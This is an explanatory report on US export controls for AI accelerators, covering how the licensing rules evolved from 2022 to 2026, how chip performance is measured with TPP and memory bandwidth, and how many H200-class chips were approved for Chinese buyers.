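# Export controls on AI chips: how many US chips should be sold abroad

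## AI chips, export licences and how the rules reached their present form

The United States government uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may obtain the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips. Since October 2022 they have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the best ones to China, and in 2023 the department extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. It has rewritten the rules several times since, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them, and people inside and outside the government still disagree about how many chips should be sold abroad.

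### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which determine the output it produces for a given input. Training is the search for good values of those weights. A computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this step over trillions of words. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and most of these calculations are independent. An AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them at the same time, while an ordinary processor handles only a few at once.

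No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, or even hold all of it in memory. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips, which exchange their results after each step. Slow links leave the chips idle. The speed of these links, called interconnect bandwidth, was a major factor in the first version of the US rules.

Inference is the use of a finished model, whose weights no longer change. The model produces its answer one fragment of a word at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the weights from memory again. This often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, can read about 4.8 trillion bytes a second. One H200 running a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each therefore cannot produce more than about 70 fragments a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. The operator can still serve many users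 with each read of the weights. To speed up this reading, accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor.

Training and inference have grown harder to separate. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts. Each attempt requires inference, so chips bought to serve customers can also help train the next model.

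### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that companies can buy, and AMD is its main American rival. Google and Amazon also design accelerators, largely for their own data centres. None of these companies manufactures its own accelerators. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI processors.

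Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. CSIS's *Export Controls*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell for a Washington think tank, places the H200 in TSMC's 5–4 nm generation and Nvidia's later Vera Rubin in the 3 nm generation. A plant for such processes costs tens of billions of dollars and needs lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands knows how to build. After fabrication, TSMC packages the chip by mounting the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base. Most of the world's supply of this memory, called HBM, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A shortage at any of these stages delays the finished chip, so TSMC can have enough processors but be unable to finish accelerators because it lacks memory.

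China lacks several links in this chain. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators with older equipment. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) judge that the H200 still has more mature software, better networking across large clusters and higher performance per watt than the Ascend series. They add that the gap narrows when engineers tune a Chinese system to one task.

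### How an export licence works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, it is the main American statute on "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Export Administration Regulations implement the Act, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces them. The regulations cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within the same foreign country.

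A company that wants to ship a chip first looks for it on a control list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so companies can't avoid the rules by shipping the chips inside servers. Within 3A090, paragraph .a covers the most powerful chips, paragraph .b covers the next tier down, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The company then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, because any of these can mean it needs a licence. If it does, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

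What happens next depends on the licensing policy for that combination of chip and buyer. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless they see a special reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses a presumption of approval for some friendlier destinations. The policy also affects how many companies apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more willing to apply when they have a real chance of approval. Under case-by-case review, officials can approve many chips one month and few the next without any change to the published rule, so its text is a poor guide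 to how many chips are exported.

The strictest policies apply to countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations list as Country Group D:5. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply the covered chips to any firm whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in one of these places, even if the chips are going elsewhere. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to supply those as well.

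US export controls would have little effect on AI chips without the foreign direct product rule, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The rule applies US regulations to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip plant relies on American design software and machines, so nearly every advanced chip qualifies. BIS used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped making chips for the company. The version for AI chips now applies to destinations worldwide.

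Congress also made these rules easy to change. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a regulation becomes binding. The agency can issue a rule that takes effect on the day of publication, and it can take comments afterwards or not at all.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Biden administration released the first controls on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain machines for making semiconductors. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The limits on machines took effect on the day of release. BIS later defended the speed, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

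The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the purpose of the controls at more length a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wrote that China wanted advanced chips to build AI models, and that such models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also said it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. One of the 43 public comments it answered already raised the argument about market share. In it, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that leave US companies at a disadvantage.

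The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both high processing speed and a fast interconnect, the link to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing speed but an interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in the rule. The first was relying on interconnect speed, since a manufacturer could understate the figure or sell chips with adjustable links. The second was underestimating what a developer can do with a large quantity of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. This matters for any argument about export volumes, because a buyer with enough weaker chips can still assemble any amount of computing power.

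BIS revised the test in October 2023. It dropped interconnect bandwidth, as the consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert* noted, and relied on processing performance and performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. The density measure stops a designer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each pass. The revised rule also required licences for exports to dozens of countries beyond China, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, although for most of these BIS presumed approval unless the buyer had a parent company based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Nvidia again designed a product for the Chinese market, the H20, with much lower processing performance but very fast memory, a combination that suits inference better than training. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list.

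In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

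The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for the year and a half it took to replace it, which caused confusion about older requirements that the rule had moved or restated. For example, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms outside China to a different section of the regulations, and companies asked whether that requirement had lapsed along with everything else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance telling exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales. A Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), links the delay to billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

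Policy on direct sales to China moved back and forth over the same period. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with a 25 percent charge paid to the US government. The H20 had been the most powerful chip that Chinese firms could legally buy, and Tang and Tran put its power at about a sixth of the H200's. BIS wrote the decision into the regulations on 15 January 2026 by giving chips of the H200's class the case-by-case review described above.

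The most recent change widened the controls. On 19 November 2026 an interim rule took effect that extends the licensing system to large-scale remote access by Chinese companies to chips in foreign data centres, adds five countries to those that need licences, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI, because an executive order has changed the official term.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a clear trend since 2022 towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That is a fair description of what the rules cover, but it fits less well with what China may buy directly, since the H200 is a far better chip than anything the 2023 rules allowed.

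### The question, and who disagrees about it

Recent American policies have all allowed some chip sales and restricted others, though both sides in the dispute sometimes speak as if the only choice were to sell or refuse. Officials have to decide how many chips the United States should let go abroad, of what quality, to whom, and on what conditions. These terms depend on one another. An official who would refuse 100,000 H200s to a Chinese developer might approve the same number for an American cloud company in Malaysia, or might approve the Chinese order if it were for H20s. The January 2026 rule sets all four terms for China. It allows sales of chips up to roughly the H200's performance, provided that the seller ships no more than half as many to China as to American customers, the buyer screens its own users, and a laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

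People who want fewer exports fear that American chips will help China build AI systems that match or threaten those of the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, is among the most prominent members of Congress who hold this view. Supporters of more exports fear that if the United States refuses to sell, China will perfect its own chips and American firms will lose the world market. Their best-known advocate has been Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and until recently its chief executive. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Caputo and Curi (2026) credit Huang with largely persuading President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent on the United States.

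*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 in a scandal over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. The affair made public a months-long quarrel within the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, the Departments of State and Defense and the US trade representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List. "Commerce has the pen," he added. *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* (Catalini and Rugaber) described his remarks as an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

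Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed officials and other insiders, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and again on 5 November, and that Lutnick held it up each time. They say Lutnick warned Trump that the controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. Anonymous accounts of a cabinet feud usually serve somebody's interest, and these mostly favour Bessent's side. The split itself is not in doubt, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign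 Relations, said the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, 2026).

Trump declined to take a side. "They both are acceptable but they are different views," he told reporters on 16 November, hours after his administration had released the stricter rule. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may still amend it.

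## How to count exported chips: units, performance and computing power

Officials must choose a unit of measurement before they can limit chip exports, and the choice affects the result. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the accelerators it develops with Google. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that this was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful.

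### Chips, dollars and megawatts

It is not always clear what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 is a single product that contains two B200 accelerators, and each B200 joins two silicon dies, so a news report could accurately give a shipment of 1,000 GB200s as 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 chips. A plain count also gives an H20 the same weight as the more powerful H200.

Dollar figures are easier to find because chipmakers publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue of Nvidia and AMD and divides it among their chip models. The resulting chip count depends heavily on the assumed price. A billion dollars buys 40,000 chips at $25,000 each but only 25,000 at $40,000. Policy can also affect prices. *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, suggested that competition for scarce chips could let Nvidia raise prices enough to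 cover the 25 percent charge on sales to China. Revenue from China would then rise even if Nvidia sold no more chips there. Nvidia's accounts also combine H100 and H200 sales, so Epoch AI has to model when buyers switched from the H100 to the H200 before it can estimate how much memory bandwidth they received.

Data centres are usually measured by their electric power. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so one megawatt could supply about 1,430 of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips, so in practice a megawatt supplies about half that number. Any conversion from power to computing power goes out of date quickly, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI lists the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, as having computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, 1.1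 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. That is about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100 equivalent, and both figures include much besides the chips.

### Total processing performance

US rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the definition in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal:

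TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically do in a second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. Speeds on their datasheets already include this doubling, so anyone working from a datasheet multiplies the advertised speed only by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

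The TPP formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers, though with larger rounding errors. A B200 can do 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 36,000 in all three cases. When the results differ, the exporter must use the highest. Nvidia's B300 does three times as many operations a second at 4 bits as at 8, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), in which the Washington think tank IFP warned against large sales. The B300's TPP is therefore one and a half times the figure calculated from its 8-bit speed.

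A chip's advertised speed can be twice the figure used for export controls. Nvidia's product page lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and a footnote in AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024), a server maker's copy of the specifications, adds "With sparsity." The chip reaches that speed only if developers have set two of every four weights to zero, so that it can skip half the multiplications. The dense figure assumes no skipping, and Qualcomm (2025), which designs its own AI processors, treats it as the true performance of the hardware. BIS also requires the dense figure, which for the H200 is 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. With the sparse figure, the TPP would be 31,664, and the H200 would be too powerful for the rule that BIS wrote to allow its sale.

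Published comparisons often mix sparse and dense figures. TechInsights credited the H200 with 13 times the computing performance of the H20, but it had compared the H200's sparse figure with the H20's dense one. The ratio of the dense figures is 6.7. *nvidia dc chips comparison*, a table on a personal website, makes the opposite error by listing the H100's sparse figure (3,958) in the same row as the B200's dense figure (4,500). This makes the B200 look barely faster, when it is more than twice as fast.

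### H100-equivalents and the main chips compared

Researchers often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By this measure, 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100s, and 100,000 B200s count as about 227,000. One H100-equivalent normally equals 15,832 TPP. The B300 is an exception because its TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, while its H100-equivalent figure is based on its 8-bit speed.

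The speeds in this table are all for dense computation. The last column shows how many chips it takes to reach 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing.

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillion per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | H100-equivalents | Maximum power (watts) | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 400 | 5,068 |
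| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 1.0 | 700 | 758 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 700 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1,000 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 1,000 | 334 |

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they use the same processor die. They differ in memory, which TPP ignores.

### The thresholds now in force

Under the January 2026 rule, BIS will consider a sale to China case by case only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is a processor's working memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one form of it. The bandwidth definition in the Federal Register (2026) also covers memory chips outside the processor's package and any memory traffic that the exporter has not already counted as interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't escape the limit by moving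 the memory elsewhere.

The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. The MI325X, which BIS also gives as an example, comes within one percent of the TPP limit, so the agency seems to have set that limit just above AMD's chip. The B200 exceeds both limits.

BIS used two different units for the volume limit in this rule. The preamble limits shipments to China to half of the "total product shipped" to American customers, but the binding text compares aggregate TPP. The two tests give the same answer for a single model, but they would give different answers if BIS let an exporter pool several models. For example, if a company had sold 100,000 H20s and 100,000 H200s in the US, a limit of half by number would let it ship 100,000 chips to China, all of which could be H200s. A limit of half by TPP would allow only about 57,500 H200s.

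For rented computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit on the total instead of on each chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, counted across linked data centres as well as within a single one. That is 758 H200s. The chips alone would draw about half a megawatt and would need a data centre of roughly one megawatt. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as keeping restricted companies from accessing computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models.

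TPP is a speed, so it has to be multiplied by time to show what a customer could train. If 758 H200s ran for a year at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, which is typical for a large training run, they would complete about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. A customer at the threshold would need about 26 years to repeat that run. The same customer could still adapt an existing model or serve one to many users, but TPP is a poorer guide for that work.

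### What the H20 shows about memory

The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, which is more than the H100 has. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run a model for a single user. With a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, an H20 can produce at most about 57 tokens a second, compared with 69 for an H200 and 48 for an H100. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 at this task, although the H100 has almost seven times its TPP.

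The H20 loses this advantage as the number of users grows. One read of the weights can serve all of them, but each user adds more arithmetic. Each fragment takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations. At 296 trillion operations a second, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H200 reaches its limit at about 206. The H20 is also slow to read long prompts, because a chip can process all the fragments of a prompt together, and its speed then depends on arithmetic. A prompt of 10,000 fragments would take the H20 at least 4.7 seconds, against 0.7 for the H200. These figures are theoretical best cases and leave out the record of the conversation so far, which the chip also has to keep in memory and read for each user. Long conversations therefore make memory more important, which helps the H20.

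This makes it hard to say how many H20s equal one H200. A developer training a model would need at least 6.7 H20s to replace one H200, but a company answering a few users at a time might need little more than one. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that even within inference for AI agents, the amount of arithmetic needed per unit of memory bandwidth varies substantially with the task and the model's design.

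Growth rates also depend on the unit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth in total memory bandwidth at 4.1-fold a year. An official who tracked only TPP would have missed much of the increase in what chips can do for users.

Counting output, in fragments of text per second, would come closer to what buyers want, but the figure varies too much to be of much use in a licence. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that all the chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion fragments a second for one type of model, a 40-fold range that depends on how much text each request includes. Memory bandwidth is a fixed property of the chip that a laboratory can test, and the January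 2026 limit on it deals with part of the problem. However, the H20, at 4.0 terabytes a second, is still well within that limit.

Exporters must also report each chip's interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in its package, but the rule sets no maximum for either. The calculation does not include software or reliability.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

Manufacturers can try to design chips that fall just below any published threshold. The 2023 rule put a chip in the most restricted class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0, just above the 4,800 and 5.92 thresholds. If Nvidia had split the design into three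 equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, and would still have been in the most restricted class. Splitting it into four would have put each chip below the 1,600 threshold, at 1,248, but the buyer would have had to connect four times as many chips.

BIS added a second class for somewhat weaker chips, telling exporters that some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI", Export Compliance Daily reported. This class begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is about 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is about 9 percent below 3.2. Its density is low because it uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled. Nvidia kept the fast memory, which the rule did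 not measure. When the Trump administration wanted to stop H20 sales in April 2025, it had to send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence on the basis of memory and interconnect bandwidth.

The 2026 performance limits also allow a chip to be designed to fit within them. A chip with one of the B200's two dies and half its memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, inside both limits. The volume limit protects against such a chip better than either performance limit does. It depends on American sales of the same product, so a chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have an allowance of zero.

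A limit on each chip also matters less when the buyer can connect many chips. IFP argues that performance per dollar is the better measure in that case, and estimates that the H200 offers about 70 percent as much as the B300 for 8-bit training. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match an American training cluster by spending around 50 percent more. If developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, the H200's figure falls to about 20 percent. In either case, the buyer's budget and the number of chips licensed would determine how much computing power the buyer obtained.

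### Fixed limits and faster chips

When BIS adopted the TPP figure of 4,800, that was roughly the score of the best chip of the previous generation. The B200's TPP is 7.5 times as high. The limit of 21,000 for possible sales to China is only 58 percent of the B200's score, and if BIS doesn't change it, the chips on offer to China will fall further behind with each new American generation.

A fixed total also becomes a smaller share of the world's supply over time. The chips in Epoch AI's database had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is about 1/20,000 of that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so the threshold's share of new supply halves over the same period.

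A customer can do more over time with 12,000,000 TPP, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of the decline. Regulators would therefore have to lower a limit over time to keep a particular capability out of reach, but raise it to keep China a fixed distance behind the United States.

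## How many chips China may buy, and how many it received

The January 2026 licensing rule allows direct sales of H200-class chips to China, capped at a share of American sales, but the Chinese government has kept most of them out. Both governments acted in much the same way in 2025 over a weaker chip, the H20.

### The H20 as a precedent

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring one. Sales stopped at once, and Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments because the chip had little appeal outside China. Three months later, the administration "quietly reversed its policy" and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's guide to the controls, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

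In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors the government had not published any regulation setting out the payment.

The new licences led to few sales. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement began, but about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, when it had licences.

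### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the press release announcing the rule that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule does not entitle anyone to a licence, and an application that fails its conditions still faces a presumption of denial.

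Besides meeting the performance limits, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, according to the summary in the Federal Register. The binding text has no such cutoff, so an exporter could argue that a chip released later qualifies.

Only exports from the United States qualify. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first. The same presumption applies if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, so on paper Alibaba can buy them more easily for a data centre in China.

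The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, and that chip plants will not divert capacity from American users to fill Chinese orders. The second requirement is hard to check when those plants are full.

The rule excludes military and intelligence users, companies on the Entity List, and weapons programmes. The buyer must describe how it screens its own users and secures its buildings, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the Chinese and other restricted customers who will rent the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to give users not named in the licence the weights of any model trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes many of its models, from releasing the weights of a model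 it trained on licensed H200s. BIS has few ways to enforce this promise inside China.

Finally, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory may choose a sample from each batch to test. The press release says the tests verify "performance and security", but the regulation names four properties: processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. Testing can therefore catch a more powerful chip labelled as an H200, but it cannot show who will use the chip after delivery.

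### What the 50 percent cap allows

The cap is half of all units of a product that American customers have received since its launch. Suppose Nvidia had shipped 900,000 H200s to American customers by the end of 2025 and shipped another 100,000 in 2026. It could then ship China half of that total, or 500,000 chips, all in 2026. China would receive five times as many H200s that year as American customers did.

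The allowance doesn't shrink when American buyers move on to newer chips, because the running total of American sales never falls. This favours old chips that once sold widely. A new chip with 10,000 American sales has an allowance of only 5,000, even if it is far weaker than the H200.

The cap also doesn't account for the other chips American customers buy. If they had bought 3 million B200s along with their 1 million H200s, they would hold the equivalent of about 7.8 million H100s, and China's 500,000 H200s would come to about 6 percent of that. Without the B200s, the figure would be 50 percent, but China's allowance would be the same. Each additional product adds its own allowance, so if American customers bought 200,000 MI325Xs, China could buy another 100,000 chips.

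A cap on China's total computing power, set as a percentage of American purchases of all AI chips, would avoid these problems. But BIS would need to collect sales data from every supplier, whereas the present cap requires only the exporter's own records for one product. The present cap's text also counts chips exported without saying how BIS should treat approved licences that exporters have not yet used.

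### The 25 percent charge

The government collects the 25 percent payment that Trump announced in December as a tariff, separately from the January rule, which does not mention it. The day before the rule took effect, Trump put a 25 percent duty on a narrow class of chips that includes the H200 and the MI325X. He did so under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the duty falls mainly on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the arrangement routed the chips through the country so that the government could collect this money.

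The government chose this roundabout form because a direct charge on exports would face two legal obstacles. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court applied this strictly in 1998, when it struck down a harbour charge based on the value of exported cargo. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids the government to charge a fee to consider a licence application. Both objections applied to the 15 percent share of H20 revenue. An import duty has a firmer legal basis because it becomes due when the chip enters the country. A critic could still argue that a tariff charged only on chips that will leave the country is in substance an export tax, but the exporters, who are best placed to sue, wanted the sales.

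Another objection, one of principle, is that the government has no security reason to charge for a safe sale, and charging for a dangerous one does not remove the danger. The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving more sales. That interest is small so far. Nvidia's licensed sales in its latest quarter were $2.4 billion, and 25 percent of that would be $600 million. Chinese buyers have been paying far more than 25 percent above the normal price, which weakens the possible defense that the charge makes computing power more expensive for Chinese developers.

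### Sought and approved

Reports on the H200 often confuse the number of chips that companies asked to sell with the numbers that BIS approved, that buyers received and that Nvidia recorded as sales. The numbers requested and approved come from licence records that the government normally keeps secret. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a press release of 19 November, reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Mast, a Florida Republican, published the underlying records under a provision of the 2018 Act. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved.

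BIS had therefore approved about 26 percent of the chips that companies asked to sell. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names seven of the buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
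| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These buyers account for 572,000 chips, about two-thirds of the total. BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips per supplier, since that figure comes up so often. If so, ByteDance and Tencent doubled their quota by applying through both American suppliers.

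The AMD approvals are large for a company with a small share of the market. If all 300,000 chips were MI325Xs, the cap would require AMD to ship at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers before exporting the full number.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, said the approvals were "not that many" and called H200 shipments to China a "rounding error" beside the size of the market, Inquisitr reports. "Rounding error" is fair for the chips shipped so far, but "not that many" understates the approvals. If they were all for H200s and MI325Xs, the approved chips would have the computing power of about 1 million H100s, or roughly 7 percent of that of all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026.

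The committee objects mainly to who the buyers are. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. McGuire, the former Biden official, told Reuters that this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review", according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The department added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule does not refer to the list, so being on it does not by itself disqualify a buyer, though a careful reviewer would want to know why a company was listed.

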